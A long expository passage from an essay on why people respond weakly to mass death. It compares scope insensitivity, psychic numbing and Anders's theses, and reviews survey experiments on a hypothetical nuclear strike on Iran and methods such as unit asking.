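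In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US government said it would consider a survey unreliable if its results showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Economists have argued ever since about what counts as inadequate. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2012 Desvousges and two co-authors proposed criteria for judging whether a difference in valuations was large enough, and showed that nearly all earlier studies lacked the data to apply them.

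Diamond had proposed a stricter standard. What people would pay for two things together should equal what they would pay for the first, plus what they would pay for the second once they had received and paid for the first. Applying this to the birds requires assuming that people are indifferent between a programme that stops oil from killing some number of birds and one that adds the same number to the population. Carson rejects this assumption. Many people object to companies killing birds with oil, not just to there being fewer birds. So there is no agreed figure that the elasticity should reach.

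The best evidence for Carson's side comes from comparing surveys with behaviour. In a meta-analysis, he and his colleagues examined 616 comparisons from 83 studies that estimated the value of roughly the same good both by asking people and by observing what they did, such as how far they travelled to reach a park. The two kinds of estimate correlated at between 0.83 and 0.98. People's survey answers therefore seem to reflect differences in value about as well as their behaviour does, at least for goods that they use. The answers about the birds can't be checked this way, because people don't visit the oil ponds in Oklahoma to see the nets, which leaves no comparable behaviour to observe.

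Economists have not settled the dispute. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, review the explanations for insensitivity and analyse a survey about preventing oil spills of four sizes. They note that researchers have recently been moving away from the conventional tests as the complexity of the problem becomes clearer. Carson has shown that insensitivity is not inevitable, but valuations can differ by a statistically significant amount between two groups and still respond very weakly to quantity.

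### One quantity or several

Most of the striking results come from separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one quantity. In joint evaluation, where each person sees several, people nearly always value the larger quantities more. For example, Kogut and Ritov's participants chose to help seven sick children rather than one.

One reason is that a number such as 20,000 is hard to judge alone. Most people don't know how many waterfowl die in a normal year, so they can't tell whether 20,000 is a lot. Someone who also sees 2,000 and 200,000 has a scale, and a hint that the number is supposed to matter. Another reason may be that feelings are better for ranking things than for measuring them, as *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* proposes. A person who goes by feeling can easily tell that 200,000 deaths are worse than 2,000, but only if they see both numbers.

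Critics of the surveys reply that joint evaluation merely prompts people to be consistent, so that they write down a larger sum when they see a larger number, without much thought about either. Carson's counterexample is a survey about Mono Lake in California, where the state was considering raising the water level. Respondents valued the first rise highly and the second even more. They valued the third much less because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers, so they were clearly not just offering more money for more water.

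But even in joint evaluation, people do not multiply the value of each animal by the number lost. Kahneman and Ritov told participants about declines in animal populations, varying both the species and the size of the decline, and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to each species. Participants gave more for appealing animals and for larger declines, but the two effects were additive. If people cared about the number of animals lost, a larger decline should have raised the contribution more for a species they loved than for one they hardly cared about. They seem to have treated the size of the loss as one more feature of the problem, like the animal's appeal.

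Joint evaluation does not necessarily reveal what people really value either. In one study, people who considered only protection from oil spills off Alaska would pay $85 for it. Others, who first named a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up, allocated 29 cents to the same protection. The $85 may be too high because respondents forgot everything else that needed money, but few people who care at all about Alaska's coast would defend 29 cents as the right amount.

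Boyle thinks separate evaluation is an unfairly hard test, because shoppers can compare alternatives before they buy. This is a good defence of the survey respondents, but separate evaluation is often the more realistic test for predicting how people respond to news of a single disaster.

### From oil ponds to human extinction

Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity*, published online on 14 May 2007, introduced many readers outside economics to these studies. It begins with the bird study's three groups and their answers of $80, $78 and $88, then covers the Ontario lakes and the wilderness areas, and gives the typical image as an explanation. His 2008 chapter on global risks used the same research to argue that people do not respond to the difference between an ordinary disaster and the loss of billions of lives. The bird study has since been a standard example in writing on existential risk.

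The popular version claims more than the surveys established. A summary accompanying a later repost of the essay says that the human brain "can't represent large quantities", and that saving 200,000 birds does not produce anywhere near a hundred times the "emotional impact and willingness-to-pay" of saving 2,000. Desvousges and his colleagues measured only willingness to pay, not emotion, and they explicitly declined to say what caused the result. People who respond to quantities when they see several at once can evidently represent them well enough to rank them.

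Proportional payment is also a poor standard for an individual. A household that offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $80,000 for two million, which almost nobody could pay every year. The standard makes more sense for a government or a large charity, which can move money between causes and should normally spend more where it can save more lives.

Studies of harm to people are therefore stronger evidence about how people respond to existential risk than studies of harm to birds. In a laboratory study by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene, participants would pay the same amount when the number of lives saved was ten times larger. Respondents to the British road survey showed some sensitivity to numbers, but they valued preventing three times as many injuries only 29 per cent more. Together, these results make it plausible that someone given a single death toll for a possible catastrophe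 will respond much as they would to one ten times smaller.

Even these studies compare larger and smaller numbers of victims in scenarios where the world survives. In the bird study, the largest loss was about 2 per cent of the waterfowl in one region of the United States, and no participant was asked what they would pay to save the last of the birds.

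## How the three accounts compare, and what nuclear-strike experiments show

Apocalypse blindness, psychic numbing and scope insensitivity all describe people who respond too little to a very large loss, but the accounts differ about which response is missing. Anders wanted people to be afraid and to hold back from killing. Slovic wanted them to feel compassion and help. The economists only wanted survey answers to change with the quantities involved.

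| | Apocalypse blindness | Psychic numbing | Scope insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | Imagination and fear, and with them the inhibition against killing | Feeling | Stated value, in money or in choices |
| Whose failure | Makers and users of weapons, and the public that lets them continue | Lifton: survivors, later everyone under nuclear threat. Slovic: donors and bystanders | Survey respondents and donors |
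| Cause | Technology has outgrown imagination and feeling | Lifton: self-protection. Slovic: feelings that evolved for small groups | Disputed: a typical image, moral satisfaction or a bad survey |
| Emotion that matters | Fear and remorse | Lifton: terror and grief. Slovic: compassion | None in particular |
| Evidence against it | People resist a larger killing more than a smaller one when the method is the same | Lifton: no sign of a suppressed feeling. Slovic: feeling that keeps pace with the number of victims | Payments that rise roughly in proportion, even when each person sees only one quantity |

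These failures can occur separately. In the larger Darfur experiment, only the donations failed to grow with the number of children. An officer may feel sick at the thought of a burning city and still launch the missile. Someone may also refuse on principle without feeling anything. A survey in which payments don't rise with the number of birds is therefore weak evidence about what keeps people from killing.

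Anders and Slovic agree most closely on how one failure leads to another. In Slovic's 2007 model, attention and mental images produce feelings, and feelings move people to help. Anders thought that people who cannot picture a deed cannot regret it either, so nothing holds them back. Slovic also quotes the journalist Samantha Power, who wrote that bystanders to genocide could retreat to the "twilight between knowing and not knowing", which is very close to Anders's distinction between knowing and grasping. But Slovic is explaining why people don't help, and Anders why they don't refrain from harm. Someone numb to the deaths of strangers probably won't help them, but he wouldn't necessarily kill them, because habit, law and principle restrain people too.

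Anders was writing mainly about people who might do the killing. He objected to the phrase "suicide of humanity" because it spreads the blame so widely that nobody is guilty. In a passage quoted by the editor of the Spanish edition of his theses, he calls it absurd to claim that most people had wanted, planned or built the bomb. He blamed those who controlled its production and use, and anyone who understood the danger and failed to warn others. Slovic writes mainly about bystanders. In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270, although the force's commander believed that 5,500 reinforcements could have saved tens of thousands of people. Numbness may help explain that decision, but a weak inhibition against killing does not, because the council wasn't doing the killing.

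Anders's and Slovic's accounts of the cause are easy to combine. Slovic argues that feeling evolved to protect individuals and their small family and community groups from dangers that were present and visible. If so, the limit is very old and modern weapons have made it dangerous, which is roughly what Anders believed. Lifton's account fits less well because he treats numbing as a defence, which should relax when the danger passes, whereas an inherited limit would stay the same in peace and war.

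The emotions in the three accounts differ more than they first appear to. Fear for oneself doesn't depend on how many others die, since a person can die only once, whether a war kills ten thousand people or everyone. Anders therefore asked for a "loving" fear on behalf of everyone, including future generations, which is fairly close to Slovic's compassion. Anger hardly figures in any of the accounts, although an angry person may want more of the enemy to die.

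Anders's claim about inhibition, in thesis 11, is easier to test than his complaint that people feel too little fear. If the claim is right, and two killings differ only in the number of victims, people should resist the larger one no more than the smaller, and perhaps less.

### Four response curves

A response curve gives the strength of a response, such as feeling or inhibition, for each number of deaths n. Here are four simple ones, all of which start at about 1 for a single death:

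- Proportional: v(n) = n
- Flattening: v(n) = n^0.5
- Flat: v(n) = 1
- Rising then collapsing: v(n) = n^0.5 × e^(−n/1,000)

The last formula is only an illustration, since neither Anders nor Slovic gave one. It multiplies the flattening curve by a factor that stays close to 1 for small numbers and falls almost to 0 above about 10,000. The response peaks at 500 deaths. The 1,000 in the formula is arbitrary, but it puts the collapse between the ten deaths that Anders thought people could perhaps imagine and the hundred thousand that he thought they couldn't.

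| Deaths | Proportional | Flattening | Flat | Rising then collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,443 | 1 | practically 0 |

The flattening curve is enough to describe scope insensitivity, though the answers in the bird study were almost flat. It also describes Slovic's psychophysical numbing, but compassion fade requires a curve that falls. Lifton's survivors don't fit any of the four, because their numbness depended on what they had been through, not on a number they had read.

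Anders makes two claims that need different curves. The flattening curve is enough for the Promethean gap. If a weapon's effects grow in proportion to the deaths and feeling grows with the square root of the deaths, the effects are about three times as large as the feeling at ten deaths and nearly 90,000 times as large at eight billion. But Anders also claims, in thesis 11, that inhibition weakens as the deed grows, and this requires a curve that comes down.

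Evidence for a flattening curve therefore doesn't establish Anders's collapse. On that curve, the response to eight billion deaths is still 283 times as strong as the response to a hundred thousand, and a larger killing is always harder to commit than a smaller one. If responses keep rising, however slowly, that is evidence against a collapse over the range of numbers tested.

The response per victim does fall on the flattening curve, from 1 for a single death to about 0.003 for each of a hundred thousand. On the flat curve, it falls in exact inverse proportion to the number of deaths. Anders used the same phrase, "inverse proportion", to describe inhibition and remorse in 1956. He may have correctly noticed that each victim counts for less in a larger killing, and mistaken this for a weaker inhibition against the killing as a whole.

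### A nuclear strike on Iran

The closest test of thesis 11 comes from two political scientists, Sagan and Valentino, who were studying a different question. Many scholars thought that since 1945 Americans had developed a taboo against using nuclear weapons and against killing civilians. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested this with a story modelled on President Truman's decision to bomb Japan.

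Respondents read an invented news report about a war that begins when Iran attacks the United States in response to severe sanctions. An American invasion stalls after months of heavy losses. The president can continue the ground war, in which about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or drop a single nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into unconditional surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. The death toll rises twentyfold while the weapon and the target stay the same, a comparison that Anders's example of the button doesn't include.

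About 56 per cent preferred the strike to the ground war when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million, according to Scientific American. When asked whether they would approve if the president went ahead, regardless of their own preference, about 59 per cent in each group said yes. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that the lack of a drop was "statistically insignificant, but politically, I think, very significant", The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported.

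Preference for the strike fell by eight points and approval stayed level, so neither result shows that people find a larger killing easier. About 44 per cent chose to go on fighting even though the bomb would end the war and save 20,000 Americans, which suggests that people still had some inhibition at 100,000 deaths. Some of them may have been worried about nuclear retaliation rather than the people of Mashhad, so this is not a pure measure of inhibition against killing.

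In another version, the president could kill 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67 per cent of respondents preferred this to the ground war, about eleven points more than the share who preferred a nuclear strike with the same death toll. These respondents were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than ordinary bombs, although Anders thought a weapon that kills a whole city at the press of a button made killing easy.

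The level approval looks like a flat curve, but a flattening curve can produce it too. Suppose a respondent gives the life of an American soldier w times the weight of an Iranian civilian's. The strike seems worthwhile if

w × v(20,000) > v(civilian deaths)

On the proportional curve, a respondent will support the bomb that kills 100,000 only if w is more than 5, and the one that kills 2 million only if w is more than 100. On the flattening curve, the thresholds are about 2.2 and 10. The larger death toll changes the minds only of people whose w lies between the two thresholds. If most respondents either refuse to bomb a city at all or value their own soldiers' lives far more than foreigners' lives, support will hardly change, even if everybody finds 2 million deaths more than four times as bad as 100,000.

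Sagan himself emphasised loyalty. In Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, he says he was not surprised that Americans valued their own troops more than foreign civilians, but was disturbed by how much more: "That's a 1-to-100 ratio." If people's concern follows the flattening curve, a respondent could accept that ratio while valuing one soldier at only a little more than ten civilians. This is still a strong preference, but numbness to numbers would make it look about ten times stronger than it is.

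### Retribution and loyalty

Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, gave the same story to 444 Americans in August 2019. Approval was 34.5 per cent when the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and 33.9 per cent when it would kill 2 million. Approval again barely changed with the death toll, but the earlier majority in favour did not replicate. The researchers say that the sample, the wording of the questions and events at the time can raise or lower support. Age may partly explain the lower support, because their respondents were 35 on average and Sagan and Valentino had found more support among people over 60.

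Slovic and colleagues interpret the two nearly equal percentages as a sign of psychic numbing. But the study measured approval rather than feeling, and its other results suggest that many supporters of the strike felt a good deal. Respondents were far more likely to approve if they considered the strike ethical or thought Iran's leaders would be morally responsible for the civilian deaths. The researchers connect this with "virtuous violence", Alan Fiske and Tage Rai's theory that people commit violence because they believe it is morally right.

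Respondents also showed how close they felt to Iranians by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Of those who chose circles that didn't touch, 47 per cent approved of the strike. Approval was only 7 and 12 per cent among those who chose the two closest pairs. About half of all respondents placed Iranians below the top of a scale that ran from ape-like ancestors to modern humans, and these respondents were considerably more likely to approve. Approval therefore varied greatly with how respondents saw the victims, but hardly at all with the number of victims.

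War on the Rocks also gives retribution as one explanation for the original result. Someone who wants to punish Iran may not mind a higher death toll, and may even welcome it. Approval could then stay level because the higher toll lowers some people's support and raises others', and the average would not show either change.

Another possibility is what Slovic and colleagues call security prominence. People who have to choose between their country's safety and foreign lives often decide based on safety alone, however many foreigners would die. They may know that 2 million deaths are worse than 100,000 but not use the number in their decision.

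Schwartz (2024) uses the ideas of in-group loyalty and virtuous violence to argue that officials are wrong to assume that a country's allies would strongly disapprove if it used nuclear weapons.

### When the number of soldiers changes

For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and several co-authors ran fourteen surveys with a total of 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024, varying the deaths on both sides. Expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, except in one pair of surveys, where the story gave no number and mentioned only political tension over the war. The bomb would again kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

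When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent chose the smaller strike and 14.8 per cent the larger. With 40,000 American soldiers at risk, support rose to 50 per cent for the smaller strike and 35.9 per cent for the larger. The death toll in Mashhad made little difference to support until American losses reached 8,000, and at 40,000 the gap was fourteen points. Where support for the two strikes clearly differed, it was lower for the deadlier one, which is the reverse of what thesis 11 predicts.

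The comments suggest that many respondents compared the two death tolls with each other instead of reacting to each separately. One respondent, who thought 2 million was too many, wrote, "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok." Such comparisons would explain the pattern, because a thousand soldiers is a tiny fraction of either civilian toll, while 40,000 is a large fraction of 100,000 but a small fraction of 2 million.

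One pair of surveys tested the flattening curve more directly. In these surveys, the bomb would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, while in another pair it would reduce them from 8,000 to zero. Both reductions save 8,000 soldiers, but on the square-root curve the first is worth only 32 and the second 89. Respondents supported the strike less when 12,000 soldiers would still die. This fits the curve, though people may also particularly like a plan that leaves no deaths on their own side.

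The surveys also help to separate retribution from loyalty. The researchers counted how many of eight punitive or related attitudes each person held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those with five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those with one or none. More than 40 per cent of these highly punitive respondents would have bombed the city to save 100 soldiers, but no more than 20 per cent would have done so when the story left out American deaths. Highly punitive people seem to need a reason to retaliate, which here is the danger to the soldiers.

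Women supported the strikes more than men whenever the story said how many soldiers would die, and less than men when it didn't. The researchers think this reflects women's stronger concern for the troops. If they are right, compassion for one side can increase support for mass killing.

Later in the survey, everyone could choose between both strikes and the ground war. The answers, averaged over all the troop numbers, were:

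| First strike offered | Chose it at first | Later chose 100,000 deaths | Later chose 2 million deaths | Later total for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Few people chose the deadlier strike once the smaller one was available, so they had noticed the difference. The researchers emphasise the rise from 27.6 to 40 per cent in the second group, which they attribute to the smaller strike seeming more acceptable by comparison with the larger one. Some of that rise needs no such explanation, since a person can reasonably reject 2 million deaths and accept 100,000. A better measure is the difference between the two totals in the last column, because by then both groups had the same three options and differed only in which strike they had seen first. On that measure, seeing the larger strike first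 raised acceptance of nuclear use by about eight percentage points.

The comparison affected people differently. After seeing both options, 59 people stopped supporting any bombing, while another 45 switched from the smaller strike to the larger. Many of those who preferred the larger strike wrote about punishing Iran, so the extra deaths were apparently part of its appeal to them.

### Evidence of more restraint

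About 70 per cent of all choices in the 2024 surveys were for the ground war. Many people explained that killing civilians was wrong even if sparing them meant more deaths among soldiers, who had knowingly accepted the risk, or that one nuclear strike would encourage others. Given these results and the 34 per cent approval in 2019, the majority that Sagan and Valentino found looks like the high end of the range, although both later studies used paid online volunteers who may not be typical of the country.

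*Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, by the peace group World BEYOND War, summarises two survey experiments from 2018 with a representative sample of Americans. In one, vivid information about the human and material damage reduced support for nuclear use. If feeling had reached a fixed limit, more vivid information should not have changed people's answers. However, the experimenters added detail without increasing the number of deaths, so the result is evidence about vividness rather than the shape of the curve.

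The real war between the United States and Iran in 2026 gives a reason to distrust the approval question in particular. People who say they would back a strike once the president had ordered it may be expecting to rally behind him. *War with No Rally* (2026) reports that no such rally occurred. President Trump's approval rating began to fall again in late July, after heavier attacks by both sides had killed several Americans. Other unpopular policies, including new tariffs, make it impossible to isolate the war's effect on that rating.

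In a poll during the war, 62 per cent of Americans opposed sending ground troops to Iran, and only 27 per cent trusted the president to make the right decisions about nuclear weapons, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone too far*. In the experiments, a ground war is already under way and the only alternative is the bomb, so some respondents who chose the bomb may mainly have wanted to get out of a war they would never have supported.

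### From a few victims to eight billion

Most experiments on giving compare one victim with two or eight. Over that range, the flattening and collapsing curves are nearly identical. For eight deaths, the flattening curve gives 2.83 and the collapsing curve gives 2.81, a difference too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. People whose compassion follows the flattening curve up to eight children might feel hundreds of times as much about a hundred thousand deaths as about one, or they might feel nothing at all. Likewise, if sympathy falls between one child and two, that doesn't mean inhibitions against killing fail at a hundred thousand deaths.

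The nuclear experiments deal with much larger numbers, but they include only two civilian death tolls, 100,000 and 2 million, which are too few to determine a curve. Since people resisted the larger strike at least about as much as the smaller one, the value they place on protecting lives is unlikely to collapse between those tolls. Slovic and his co-authors accept that this value sometimes "decreases or even collapses entirely", but they expected it to keep rising over the range they studied. A collapse could still begin at a higher toll, such as fifty million, and human extinction would kill 4,000 times as many people as the deadlier bomb.

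Extinction would also kill the respondents, their families and everyone else on their side, whereas the people of Mashhad are foreigners and, in the story, the enemy. In the 2024 surveys, people responded strongly to deaths on their own side, so they might react more to extinction than their answers about Iranian civilians suggest. Or they might avoid thinking about it, as Lifton would expect. The experiments provide little evidence either way, because the respondents are safe at home both in the story and in fact.

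Small losses are also a poor guide to how people ought to respond to very large ones. Besides the proportional curve, Slovic describes one that rises faster than the number of deaths, because very large losses threaten the survival of a whole community. If that curve is steep enough, the last 80 million deaths in Parfit's comparison could matter more than the first 7.9 billion. Experiments that ask about eight children or one city cannot show whether people's responses rise more steeply as losses approach extinction, because humanity survives in both cases.

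Anders's thesis is about people who act, but these respondents answered a questionnaire and knew nobody would die. If he was right that leaders imagine the danger no better than anyone else, ordinary people are a fair substitute for presidents in this respect. But a president also has advisers, very little time and a real weapon.

Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles on the subject published since the end of the Cold War, and concluded that the field has only begun to develop beyond scattered, one-off studies. The experiments that vary the death toll in Mashhad are more systematic, but they all use the same fictional war, which Iran starts. Much of the support for using the bomb came from people who wanted to punish Iran or save American soldiers, and neither motive would be a reason to accept a catastrophe that killed both sides.

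## Can moral imagination be stretched?

People who respond too weakly to very large losses could try to strengthen their response, or they could look for ways to act well without a stronger one. Anders favored the first option. Moral imagination is the capacity to picture and feel the effects of one's own actions, and in his 1956 essay on the bomb he called training it the decisive moral task of the day.

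### Stretching exercises

Anders proposed "moral stretching exercises", deliberate attempts to strain imagination and feeling beyond their usual limits. Earlier in the same book he had attacked "human engineering", which pushes people past their limits to make them fit their machines, and he admitted that his own demand was strikingly similar. He thought the purpose made the difference, because he wanted people to catch up with their products in order to regain hold of them rather than adapt to them. His verb for this, *einholen*, can mean to catch up with something or to haul it in, as a sailor hauls in a rope, and he meant both.

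Anders seems to have assumed that someone who fully grasped the bomb would want to be rid of it. A year later, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he wrote more carefully that people should widen their imagination until they can grasp the enormity of what they do and "accept or reject" it. A general might picture the burning city accurately and still accept it because he thinks defeat would be worse.

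Anders gave no instructions for the exercises and thought that nobody could. He thought he could describe only the moment before they begin, when a person names to himself what he has never imagined or felt, and calls across the gap to his unwilling imagination and lazy feelings as if they could hear him. Anders accepted that the exercises resemble the techniques mystics use to reach what is otherwise closed to them, except that mystics seek something beyond the human world, whereas people built the bomb themselves.

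Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* likens Anders's proposal to the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. But Ignatius left a manual, which was more practical than anything Anders offered in 1956. In its meditation on hell, for example, the person praying goes through the senses one at a time, seeing the fires, hearing the screams and smelling the smoke.

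The *Commandments* come closer to a routine. Anders wanted the reader's first thought on waking to be "Atom", and the second to be that the possible apocalypse is our own work, though we do not know what we are doing. He also gave readers sentences to repeat, such as "We humans are smaller than ourselves", so that they would be terrified by their limits and then break through them. But repetition could easily dull the fear instead. Survivors' stories soon affected Lifton less, and a reader who thinks "Atom" every morning for a year may come to think it out of habit, with little feeling.

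Anders did not know whether any of this would work, but he argued that a moralist has no right to assume that feeling cannot be stretched, because the assumption might come from laziness or an untested theory of feeling. He thought only a real attempt could settle the question. That is reasonable, but he never explained how anyone would recognise success. Someone who feels wretched after an hour of trying may be sadder than before without feeling any more for a hundred thousand people than for ten.

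In thesis 14 of the "Theses for the Atomic Age", Anders wrote that attempts to enlarge the capacity for fear will fail again and again, and may make no progress at all. He argued that each failure is still useful because it makes people wary of starting anything else whose effects exceed their capacity to fear.

This is the most practical part of the proposal, since it works even if feeling can't be stretched. An engineer who tries and fails to imagine what her weapon would do learns the limits of her imagination before she decides whether to build it. It is less clear why she should keep trying, since she should learn as much from one failure as from a hundred, unless she forgets the lesson between attempts, as Anders probably expected.

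Thesis 14 also needs limits as a rule for action. Nobody can imagine ten million children kept healthy by a vaccine, so the rule has to cover only harm. Even then it would count against every large dam whose collapse could drown more people than anyone can mourn. To distinguish the dam from the bomb, people have to compare how likely each is to cause harm and what they would gain by taking the risk, and imagination doesn't help much with that comparison.

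### Do feelings have a history?

In an appendix to the essay, Anders argued that feeling does change, but more slowly than the things people make. He thought people mistook feeling for the one constant in history because they could not imagine feelings other than the ones they were used to. In his view, human beings have no fixed nature, so every society has to shape its members, including their feelings.

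His examples came mostly from religion and art. He argued that each new religion had brought new feelings, and that Berlioz could not have felt the same as Palestrina and merely written different music. Nor, he thought, would anyone know the particular feeling in Giorgione's paintings without having seen them. This is plausible, but it only shows that feelings vary in kind. Berlioz may have had emotions unknown to Palestrina and still have been unable to mourn more people than Palestrina could.

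Anders also noticed that people brace themselves for a blow of fate, and he took this to mean that they somehow enlarge themselves to receive an event too big for them. His main example was a symphony by Anton Bruckner, the nineteenth-century Austrian composer of very long and massive works. The world of the music is so much broader than everyday life, he wrote, that the listener's soul expands to take it in, reaching a size it could not have reached on its own. Since a human being composed the symphony, people have already made at least one device that extends their capacity to feel.

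The listener's feeling may well be larger than any he has at home, but a symphony has no victims, so the example can't show that feeling grows with their number. The feeling also doesn't commit him to any particular cause. Hitler, for example, honoured Bruckner in 1937 by unveiling a bust of him in a German hall of fame.

Anders knew that people could enlarge others' feelings for their own ends. He described Nazi propaganda as the production of feelings on the most colossal scale. The party thought it necessary, he argued, because people with the right feelings would accept a system of terror more easily, perhaps even with enthusiasm. The propaganda is better evidence than Bruckner that feeling can change quickly in millions of people at once, and it is also a reason to distrust anyone who offers to change it. Anders wanted people to do the exercises on themselves and of their own will. That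 is a real difference, but a movement that trained its members every morning might not keep the exercises voluntary for long.

The symphony example also counts against the solitary exercises. In Anders's own description, the music stretches the listener's soul without any effort on his part. If feeling grows this way, a good film about nuclear war might achieve more than daily exercises done alone.

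### Asking about one child first

Psychologists have tested a method in which people start with one victim, rather than straining to take in the whole catastrophe as Anders proposed. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues introduced it in 2013 in *Unit Asking*. Donors first say how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, then decide how much to give for the whole group.

In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, 180 people considered paying for Christmas presents for 20 schoolchildren. Those who heard only about the 20 offered about $18 on average, while those who first named a sum for one child offered about $49. The method also worked with real money when 320 employees at a Chinese company could give to 40 students in rural Sichuan. Those who first answered the question about one student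 gave about 90 per cent more.

A separate group in the first experiment considered only one child and offered about $15, according to Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*. This makes it possible to work out a scope elasticity, the measure that came to 0.02 for the birds in the oil ponds:

without the first question: ln(18 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 0.06

with the first question: ln(49 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 0.40

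Proportional giving would have meant $300 for the 20 children. Even so, 0.40 is a large improvement for one extra question.

Simmons ran the experiment twice more. The method raised donations both times, by 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original, though the result in the smaller replication was not quite statistically significant. Even without the method, his participants offered more for 20 children than for one, so there was less insensitivity to correct. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in a replication also titled *Unit Asking*, found that the method increased donations for children, animals and the environment.

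But a larger gift to 20 children doesn't show that people have become more sensitive to numbers. Suppose that the gift for n children follows

gift = k × n^b

Asking about one person first could raise b, so that gifts grow faster with group size, or only k, so that people give more to a group of any size. To find out which, researchers have to ask everyone that question first and vary the size of the group.

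Maier, Caviola, Schubert and Harris did this in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023). They also tried a version with more steps, in which people named a sum for one person, then for increasingly large numbers of people, up to the whole group. Across four studies with 2,045 participants, they found no evidence that people offered more when the whole group was larger. The questions produced a single increase in the amounts offered, and in three of the four studies the version with more steps produced a bigger one. In terms of the formula, the method raised k and left b near zero. A charity could raise more money this way, but its donors would still give about the same amount for a famine that threatened ten times as many people.

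In a fifth study, researchers asked 537 participants for valuations, like those in the economists' surveys, instead of donations. These participants did respond to scope, however they were asked. So the insensitivity in the other four studies probably has something to do with giving, and is not a general inability to take in the numbers.

The method can also backfire. In one experiment, 963 Americans imagined working for an aid organisation and judged a project to treat a child and three adults for an infectious disease. Some had first judged a similar project in another village. Those whose first project was smaller or helped only adults were less motivated to support the second (67 on a scale from 0 to 100) than the control groups were (72). In a later experiment, the usual increase appeared only when both questions concerned the same project. People apparently need to see the one child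 as part of the group before they feel any pressure to be consistent.

Hsee and his colleagues attribute the effect to that pressure. Donors start out insensitive to scope, but then want to be consistent with their first answer. The first question is a small prompt to do arithmetic, and the follow-up studies suggest that people don't do very much of it. Nobody has to picture 20 children, so the method doesn't stretch the imagination in the sense Anders meant.

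In 1981 the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher proposed a grimmer version of the idea: implanting the American nuclear launch codes next to a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one man with a knife before he could kill millions. Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were appalled, because having to kill someone might distort the president's judgement and he might never press the button. The proposal was meant to create that reluctance by making the president face a single death that he could feel. It would leave his response to millions of deaths as weak as before.

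### Photographs, films and nuclear winter

In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy who had drowned and washed up on a Turkish beach. The war in Syria had already killed hundreds of thousands of people. Slovic and three colleagues studied donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees in *Iconic photographs and the ebb and flow of empathic response to humanitarian disasters* (2017). In the week after the photograph appeared, the fund received roughly a hundred times as many donations a day as in the week before. The war continued, but the surge in donations ended within about six weeks.

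The increase in monthly donors lasted longer. About ten times as many people as before had signed up to give every month, and very few cancelled in the months that followed. Their feelings had presumably faded as quickly as everyone else's, but their payments continued automatically.

Virtual reality can put people inside a scene. Fernanda Herrera and colleagues at Stanford (2018) had some participants experience losing their home in virtual reality, while others read a similar story and imagined it. The first group still had more positive attitudes towards homeless people eight weeks later, and 82 per cent signed a petition for affordable housing, compared with 67 per cent of the readers. The effect lasted longer than most, but participants experienced the life of only one person, so the result has little bearing on whether anyone can feel the difference between a hundred thousand deaths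 and two million.

The largest test of whether vivid images can close the Promethean gap took place on 20 November 1983, when about 100 million people watched *The Day After* on American television. In the film, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and leaves the survivors in a nearby town to die slowly of radiation sickness. Polls taken shortly before and after the broadcast found little change in people's views on arms policy. Researchers who questioned viewers more closely found that the film made nuclear war more prominent in their minds and made them less hopeful about surviving one. *Half a nation saw nuclear war and nobody blinked?*, a 1986 review of this work, questions whether the film really had so little effect. But nobody seems to have shown that watching it changed people for years.

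The film's weak effect on opinion has a simpler explanation than numbness. Many viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible but disagreed about how to prevent it. Someone who already believed in deterrence could leave the film more frightened and more convinced that the country needed missiles.

President Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Admirers of the film connect it to the treaty he later signed with the Soviet Union, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, but Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, and the treaty came four years after the film, following a change of leadership in Moscow. His diary does show that a film about nuclear war could move a president, although Anders thought that presidents grasped such a war no better than miners did.

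Anders himself came to see television as useful for this purpose. When West German channels showed the American series *Holocaust* in 1979, he defended it against critics who found it trivial, because viewers who could not respond emotionally to the figure of six million could grieve for one fictional family. In effect, he conceded that people feel most readily for a small number of victims, and that a storyteller should portray the catastrophe at that scale instead of trying to stretch the audience's imagination.

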